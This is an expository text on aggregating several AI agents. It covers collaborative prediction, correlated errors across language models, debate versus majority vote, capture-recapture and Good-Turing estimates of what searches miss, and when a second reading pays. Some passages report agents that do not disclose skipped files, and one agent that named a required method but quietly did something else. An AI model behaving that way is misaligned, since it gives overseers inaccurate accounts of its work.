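Nobody can write down a language model's prior, let alone confirm that two agents share one. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) replaces the assumptions of a shared prior and perfect rationality with a requirement on the agents' track records. Alice and Bob predict a long series of outcomes. For each outcome, they exchange predictions several times and then learn the true answer.

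Across all the cases where Bob said 30% and Alice then replied 40%, no rule from a chosen class, such as linear functions of Alice's own data, should have predicted much better than her 40%. The same must hold for every other pair of predictions, and for Bob's replies to Alice. Known learning algorithms can meet this requirement for linear functions, even if an adversary chooses the cases.

The result also requires a *weak learning condition*. If some rule in the benchmark, which may use both agents' data, beats a constant guess, then some rule that uses only one agent's data must also beat the constant guess, if only slightly. Linear functions with bounded coefficients satisfy this condition. Collina and colleagues prove that the weak learning condition is strictly weaker than a version of the substitutes condition for such classes of rules.

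Over a long series, the final predictions are then at least as accurate as the best bounded linear function of all the data, apart from an average error that shrinks towards zero. For perfectly rational agents with a shared prior, a similar guarantee holds for a single conversation, whatever the prior. The proven bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $K^{-1/6}$ for $K$ rounds, so halving the bound takes 64 times as many rounds.

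A linear benchmark covers some complements. Suppose Alice knows the weight of an empty lorry, Bob knows its weight when loaded, and they want to know the weight of the load. Alice's figure alone may be no help in estimating the load, but subtracting it from Bob's gives the exact answer. Bob's first estimate depends on his figure, so Alice can correct it for the weight of the lorry. Collina and colleagues use an example of this form to show why the agents must interact. Alice's best initial forecast would be the same whatever the lorry weighed, so no formula could recover the load from the two initial forecasts.

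The benchmark leaves out cases in which one fact changes the meaning of another. The best linear function of the two coins in the box predicts a 50% chance of a match every time, so Alice and Bob can meet the benchmark while learning nothing about whether the coins match. Similarly, a certificate for Lyon counts in the pumps' favour if they come from Lyon but not if they come from Gdańsk, and adding separate scores for the certificate and the factory can't account for this. The method also requires honest agents and many past cases with known answers, which a hospital making a single purchase won't have.

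### Language models that make the same mistakes

Agents may also agree because they have made the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would have given 33% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

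Assuming random choice sets the baseline for shared mistakes too low, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others and independent readers would tend to pick it too. But a coordinator has the same problem whether the shared mistake comes from the models' training or from the question.

A simple formula shows how much the overlap matters. If $n$ agents' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, their average error varies as much as that of

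$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent agents. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied it to language models that judge which of two responses is better. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) applies it to rough numerical estimates, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports error correlations for forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.

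| Group | Error correlation | Equivalent number of independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Ten judges built from small open models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Thirty numerical estimates from different small models | 0.59 | 1.65 |
| Three forecasting models | 0.77 | 1.2 |

For comparison, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

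The three frontier judges were each right more than 90% of the time, but they made mistakes together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Hossain and colleagues found that frontier models shared few mistakes with small ones. Combining six frontier judges with five small ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges from different companies, so adding weaker models to increase independence can lower accuracy.

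Pairwise correlations can also understate how often a whole group fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 language models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2%, whereas a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. The count is small, and an error in the answer key would also make every model look wrong. Still, no vote among these models could have picked the right answer to those problems, because none of them gave it.

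For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models gave the right answer. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The vote missed answers that some models got right because the models that were wrong tended to choose the same option.

All these models answered the same questions from the same material. Copies of one model that are given different documents should share fewer mistakes caused by a misleading passage, but they may still misread a legal phrase in the same way.

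### Debate without new evidence

Discussion makes agents agree more often, but it doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared debate with a simple majority vote among five agents that all received the same question. Across seven tests, a small Qwen model averaged 76.9% with voting, 73.8% with the best form of debate and 72.1% as a single agent. For a small Llama model, the figures were 72.4%, 69.9% and 62.0%. Voting's lead with Qwen depends heavily on one arithmetic test, where voting scored 99% and no form of debate scored more than 84%. On the other six, voting and the best form of debate did about equally well.

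Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which each agent's belief resembles an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each answer. The more balls an answer has, the more likely the agent is to give it. After each round, the agent adds one ball for every answer it heard, in that answer's colour.

Suppose five agents each start with six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. Each hears five answers, including its own. On average three are right, so the urn then holds nine right balls out of 15, which is still 60%. A quantity whose expected next value equals its present value is called a *martingale*. If $p_{i,t}$ is the probability that agent $i$ answers correctly in round $t$, and the agents it listens to are on average as likely to be right as it is, then

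$$\mathbb{E}\big[p_{i,t} \mid \text{all beliefs after round } t-1\big] = p_{i,t-1}.$$

In any one debate, chance will favour some answer in the first round, and that answer becomes more likely in the next. The agents therefore agree more often as the debate goes on, though on average they are no more likely to be right. In this example, a vote before the debate picks the right answer 68% of the time. A vote after one round does slightly worse, because the answers are no longer independent. The DelibTrace agents' answers also became more alike, while the facts behind them disappeared.

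The result depends on the agents giving every answer equal weight. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that expected accuracy rises if agents give more weight to confident answers and those answers are more likely to be correct. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the martingale result with a 2025 theorem by Hu and colleagues that gives conditions under which debate beats voting.

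The urn model also can't represent an agent showing the others a new document. "The pumps come from Gdańsk" isn't a vote, and an agent that has read the certificate should respond to it quite differently from one that hasn't. InfoDelphi gives its agents different documents partly to escape the martingale result, but the evidence that this helped was weak.

### How much a consensus is worth

A coordinator can judge a consensus by asking how likely the agents would have been to agree on the same conclusion if it were false. If $C$ is the conclusion, their agreement multiplies the odds of $C$ by

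$$\frac{\Pr(\text{all agents report } C \mid C \text{ is true})}{\Pr(\text{all agents report } C \mid C \text{ is false})}.$$

Suppose two agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, and yes and no start out equally likely. If their errors are independent, agreement multiplies the odds that their shared answer is right by 81 and leaves a 1% chance that both are wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, as the frontier judges' did, agreement multiplies the odds by only 14 and leaves a 7% chance. If they always make the same mistakes, agreement adds nothing to one agent's answer, which has a 10% chance of being wrong.

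Agreement should raise confidence most when each agent had enough evidence to reach the answer alone, and the evidence came from separate sources. If one agent finds in the regulator's register that the certificate covers the Gdańsk plant, and another finds the same in an inspector's report from the plant, they are unlikely to both be wrong. Their agreement is much weaker evidence if the claim in both documents came from the manufacturer's brochure. Agreement is also more convincing when the agents began with different answers and one changed its mind because of a document the other showed it, since that agent was evidently able to disagree.

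For complements, the ratio can be exactly 1. The accounts agent would report that the company is solvent, and the certificates agent would report that the certificate is valid, whether the pumps came from Lyon or Gdańsk. Their shared recommendation to buy is therefore no evidence either way about whether the certificate covers the pumps. The coordinator can check for this by asking each agent what it would have reported if the certificate did not cover the pumps. If no agent's report would have changed, the coordinator needs to put the original documents side by side.

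## Estimating what every agent missed

The coordinator can sometimes estimate how many relevant documents no agent found by having two agents search the same material and comparing what they find. It can't count the missing documents directly because nobody has a complete list of the relevant evidence, and the comparison can't reveal which documents they are.

### Capture-recapture

Suppose two agents search the same archive for incident reports about the pumps. One finds 40 reports and the other finds 30, and 20 reports are on both lists. The second agent therefore found half of the first agent's 40. If it finds reports equally well whether or not the first agent found them, its 30 are also half of all the reports in the archive, so the total is about 60. Together the agents have found 50, which leaves about 10 missing. If the agents find $n_A$ and $n_B$ items, with $m$ in common, the estimated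 total is

$$\hat N = \frac{n_A\, n_B}{m} = \frac{40 \times 30}{20} = 60.$$

This method is called *capture-recapture*. Biologists use it to count wild animals by marking and releasing one catch, then checking how many animals in a second catch are marked. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) traces the formula to work by Petersen in 1896 and Lincoln in 1930.

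The estimate is rough when the numbers are small. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) uses a corrected version, published by Chapman in 1951, that also gives a margin of error. For the incident reports, the 95% interval is about 50 to 70, so the number missing could be anywhere from none to 20.

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) lists the classic assumptions. The collection must not change between searches, the searches must be independent, and each search must have the same nonzero chance of finding each item. The coordinator must also recognise when two agents have found the same item. If it counts one incident as two because the agents described it differently, the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises.

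The overlap between two agents' findings can't be used to estimate how many reports they missed if one agent reads the first half of the archive and the other reads the second. This split halves the reading, but the agents can't find the same report, so the overlap is zero however many they missed, and the formula for the estimate divides by zero.

The formula can also be wrong when the agents' parts only partly overlap. Suppose an archive of 1,000 documents contains 100 relevant items, spread evenly. Two agents each read 600 documents, including 200 that both read, and each finds half of the relevant items it sees. Each then finds 30 items, with 5 in common, and the formula gives 180 instead of 100. The coordinator should apply the formula only to the 200 documents that both agents read. Each agent finds 10 items there, with the same 5 in common, so the formula gives 20, which is the correct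 number for those documents.

### When agents miss the same items

Now suppose the archive also contains 40 incident reports in Polish, and both agents search only in English. They still find 40 and 30 reports with 20 in common, so the estimate stays at 60, but the true total is 100. In general, if the items that one agent misses are also harder for the other to find, the method underestimates how many are missing.

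Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, show what an overlap can establish in this situation. The number of items that both agents missed is at least

$$\frac{(\text{found only by A}) \times (\text{found only by B})}{\text{found by both}},$$

provided that finding an item never makes the other agent *less* likely to find it. A small overlap can therefore show that a search is poor, but a large overlap can't show that it is complete.

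In a worked example, three AI reviewers pass 200 of 1,000 papers to human experts, who accept 120. Of the accepted papers, each reviewer alone passed 30, each pair passed 6 that the third reviewer did not, and all three passed 12. Among the accepted papers that any one reviewer did not pass, the other two each passed 30 alone and 6 together, so all three missed at least 30 × 30 / 6 = 150 good papers. The reviewers therefore found at most 44% of the good papers. The experts have not judged the other 800 papers, and if all of those are good, the reviewers found only 13%.

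*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) provides data for testing the formula. People and language models screened the titles and abstracts of 1,131 publications for a review of what people's gaze means in social situations. The review lead then read the full texts of 859 and judged 316 eligible. The table compares the formula's estimate with the number of eligible studies that both screeners in a pair missed.

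| Pair | Found by both | Found by only one | Estimated misses | Actual misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical runs of GPT-5.4 | 247 | 14 and 15 | 1 | 40 |
| One reviewer and a team of four assistants | 212 | 50 and 48 | 11 | 6 |

The two GPT-5.4 runs agreed so closely that the formula estimated they had both missed only one eligible study, but they had missed about one in eight. The estimate for the two human screeners was much more accurate. The counts of actual misses are minimums, because the 316 eligible studies include only those that at least one of four screeners passed on for full reading. Those four included both human screeners but only the first GPT-5.4 run, so the human pair's count of six is especially likely to be too low.

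Using different models helps, but they may still miss the same things. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had agents search 20 software projects for 2,457 faults that maintainers later fixed. Other models found 87% of the faults that all nine runs of GPT-5.6 Luna found, but only 5% of those that no Luna run found. If each model had found faults of a given type at random, both figures would have been between 12% and 17%.

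### Evidence found only once

Another clue to missing evidence is how many items have turned up only once. Suppose an agent reads 200 complaint letters, drawn at random from a large archive, and notes the kind of fault each one describes. Twelve kinds of fault appear in only one letter each. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next letter will describe a new kind of fault is

$$\frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{12}{200} = 6\%,$$

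where $f_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and $n$ is the number of letters. The reasoning is that if any one of the 200 letters had come last, it would have brought a new kind of fault in 12 cases.

*Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) proves that the estimate's average squared error with $n$ letters is at most $5/(n-2)$, however many kinds there are. The typical error is therefore at most about 16 percentage points with 200 letters and 5 points with 2,000. The bound covers the worst case, so the error may be much smaller.

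The 6% is a share of letters, and many kinds of fault, each very rare, could together account for it. Anne Chao's 1984 formula estimates how many kinds are missing by also using $f_2$, the number of kinds seen exactly twice. If six kinds appeared twice, it gives at least $f_1^2/(2f_2) = 144/12 = 12$ unseen kinds. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that this formula tends to underestimate, and that such estimates cover only what the same sampling method could find.

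The same reasoning limits what another agent can add. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a test by the security company Echo in which three models from different companies searched the same software. They found 121 potential flaws, of which 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two and one by all three. Each of those 100 would have been new even if the model that found it had searched last, so the last model to search would add about 33 flaws, averaged over the three models. Chang and Zhang prove that one more agent can be expected to add no more than this if it is interchangeable with the others, though a very different agent might add more.

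Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, used 24 combinations of models and supporting software to search one program for flaws. They confirmed 265 flaws, of which 38 (14.3%) were each found by only one model. One more similar combination should therefore add fewer than two. But all 24 began with the same simple script to choose which files to examine. Every combination would miss a flaw in a file the script skipped, and neither capture-recapture nor Good-Turing estimates would account for it.

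Some searches may have no stable total to estimate. Paina and colleagues found that repeated runs fit a model with a core of findings that turn up often and an unlimited supply of rare ones. Agents may also fail to do the calculation. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes an agent that was told to use capture-recapture and named the method in its work, but scaled up a small sample instead. The coordinator can avoid this by having ordinary software compare the lists.

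### Checks that don't rely on overlap

A coordinator can hide items whose location it knows and count how many the agents find. Aggarwal and Singh, in *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, describe a contest run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, that planted flaws in widely used software. The best systems found 37% of the planted flaws in the 2024 semifinals and 86% a year later. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, so finding every planted flaw wouldn't mean a program had no others.

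A small number of planted items gives only a rough estimate of how much agents miss. An agent that finds 86% of planted items would still find all 20 in a set about 5% of the time. The planted items must also resemble the real ones. In PROBE, wrong arithmetic and comparisons made up 19% of the agents' findings but 10% of the faults that maintainers fixed. Failures to handle some supported input made up 8% of the findings but 18% of the fixed faults. Planting only arithmetic errors would therefore make agents look more thorough than they are.

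Testing agents on known, real items avoids adding false documents to the files. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, checks its own literature search against the reference lists of two earlier surveys. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) uses 95 published software flaws and tells the models which files to examine. After four passes, the best of ten small models had found 65 flaws and all the models together had found 84. Nine of the 11 flaws they all missed were in programs written in C, so the developer learns where the agents are weak as well as how often they fail. But known items may be easier to find than unknown ones, since somebody has already found them.

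A *search record* reveals evidence that no agent looked at. It should list each query, each file opened, the pages read and any file that failed to open. Software should write this list, because agents often don't disclose that they skipped files. The record should also give the reason for each rejection. The coordinator can then see, for example, that nobody searched in Polish, which comparing the agents' findings would not show. The coordinator can also see whether an agent stopped too early, a problem that Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues describe in *DeepSearchQA* (2026). But a search record can't show that an agent misunderstood a document it opened.

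A second agent can catch such mistakes by rereading a random sample of each part, including documents that the first agent rejected. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, a review that used two language models to screen studies, sent low-confidence decisions to people. Its researchers also checked a random selection by hand, partly because no one would otherwise have seen a study that both models confidently rejected.

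In Chang and Zhang's conference example, having experts judge 192 of the 800 rejected papers would estimate the number of good ones to within 50, with 95% confidence. This estimate needs no assumptions about the AI reviewers, and the sample doesn't have to grow when the conference adds more reviewers. The estimate does depend on the experts' accuracy. A second agent built on the same model as the first would repeat some of its mistakes.

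Random rereading can detect frequent omissions but will probably miss a single important one. Suppose an agent rereads 100 of 1,000 documents, chosen at random, and finds no omissions. As many as 28 of the 1,000 documents could still have omissions, since a sample of 100 would miss all 28 about 5% of the time. If only the note about Gdańsk matters, the sample has a 10% chance of including it.

A search aimed at refuting the conclusion is more likely to find a decisive fact than rereading a random sample of the documents. The coordinator tells an agent to assume that buying the pumps was a mistake and look for the reason. The agent might check the regulator's list of withdrawn certificates, compare the factory's address with the one on the certificate, or ask another hospital why it returned its pumps. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a document exists that would reverse the decision, and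 that this search would find it 70% of the time if it does. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to about 3%. Rereading a random tenth of the documents and finding nothing lowers it only to about 9%. However, the targeted search doesn't estimate how much evidence is missing, and it can fail if nobody thinks of the right objection.

### How much agents miss in practice

Studies of *systematic reviews*, which try to collect every study that meets set criteria, provide some of the best measurements. None of the nine screeners that Figalová and colleagues compared found more than 84% of the eligible studies. GPT-5.4 found 83% when it received the records in files of about 100, but 67% when it received them all at once. Gemini 3 found 77% and 66%, respectively. Dividing the records seems to have helped, although other differences between the procedures could also explain the improvement.

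Another system, otto-SR, did better. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* tested it on 32,357 records from five reviews. The system found 96.7% of the relevant studies, compared with 81.7% for human researchers, and rejected irrelevant ones about as well as they did. Such results depend partly on the instructions. According to *Accuracy of Large Language Models for Literature Screening in Thoracic Surgery*, models missed studies because they applied the inclusion criteria too strictly, whereas people usually keep doubtful cases at this stage. Looser instructions raised the share found to 98%, but the researchers had revised them after examining the missed studies, so the gain may be smaller in other reviews. Agents given the same strict instructions would tend to miss the same studies.

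Agents that must find the sources themselves miss much more. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best of seven research agents retrieved 21% of the papers experts had cited. Three newer agents reached at most 25%, mainly by listing more papers. Experts don't cite every useful paper, so an agent may have found good ones that they left out. On 24 cases from *DRBench Pro*, OpenAI's o3 Deep Research scored 52% for coverage, Perplexity's system 47% and Qwen's 38%. The systems may have found some of the missing knowledge but left it out of their reports, which is the kind of omission ClaimProbe detects.

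In PROBE, agents that searched a whole software project in one session found less than 1% of the faults that maintainers later fixed. Splitting the files among many sessions raised this share roughly tenfold, and the best result was 20.8%. Most of the agents' other findings were also real faults, so the share is low partly because agents and maintainers notice different faults. Repeated runs of the same model also differed. On average, one GPT-5.6 Luna run repeated only 57% of another's findings.

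Finding more studies can change a review's stated result. The otto-SR researchers used their system to repeat and update 12 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation known for its reviews of medical evidence. They found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the originals. After people had checked the results, the combined effect became statistically significant in two reviews and lost its significance in one. Some of the added studies may have been published after the original reviews, and the first reviewers could not have missed those. A small change in an estimate can also move a result across the threshold for significance, so these three cases don't necessarily mean that doctors should change a treatment.

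### How much overlap to pay for

A second reading is worth its cost if it is likely enough to find something important. Let $r$ be the average number of relevant items per document, $p$ the share that the first reading finds, and $q$ the chance that a second reading finds an item the first one missed. If an omission costs $L$ on average and reading a document costs $c$, a second reading pays when

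$$r\,(1-p)\,q\,L > c.$$

The value of $q$ depends heavily on who does the second reading. In the gaze review, the first GPT-5.4 run missed 55 eligible studies, and the repeat run found 15 of them, or 27%. The single human reviewer missed 54, and the first GPT-5.4 run found 45 of those, or 83%. Finding one more study took about 75 extra screenings when GPT-5.4 repeated its own work and 25 when it followed the human. The 83% may be too high, because the list of eligible studies came partly from these two screeners.

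Suppose one document in 20 contains a relevant incident report, the first agent finds 80% of these reports, and each reading costs €0.10. If $q$ is 27%, a second reading pays only when missing a report costs more than €37. If $q$ is 83%, that threshold falls to €12. The coordinator should add the cost of checking whatever the second agent finds. In the gaze review, each additional study required reading about four more full texts in either case.

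Using a mix of cheap models for a second reading can work better than running an expensive model repeatedly. Simecek and colleagues found 70 of their 95 flaws for $66 by dividing 12 passes among three cheap models. Four passes by the strongest model found 65 for $128.

Overlap can be smaller if it is intended only to measure what agents miss, but it has to contain enough relevant items. To measure a finding rate of about 80% to within 10 percentage points, the coordinator needs roughly 60 items that one agent has found and the other had a chance to find. If one document in 20 yields such an item, both agents must read the same 1,200 or so documents. This is reasonable for a large archive of incident reports but impossible for a file of 100 contracts, where a complete second reading or a search for evidence against the conclusion is more useful.

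The coordinator may also have to choose between measuring the omissions and trying to reduce them. Chang and Zhang's conference can get 200 more expert judgments. A fourth AI reviewer of the same kind would add at most 30 good papers, and the experts would need to read only the new papers it passed. Reading the random sample of 192 would use nearly all the judgments, but if the reviewers tend to miss the same papers, the experts should find at least 36 good ones in it and could also estimate roughly how many remain.

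Omissions also matter more in some documents than in others, so the overlap can vary. Under Ao and colleagues' stopping condition, the coordinator can already stop when no missing item could change the decision. For the pumps, the coordinator could have two different models read every certificate and production note, and only one read the press coverage. Those two models would then each see both the restriction to Lyon and the move to Gdańsk.
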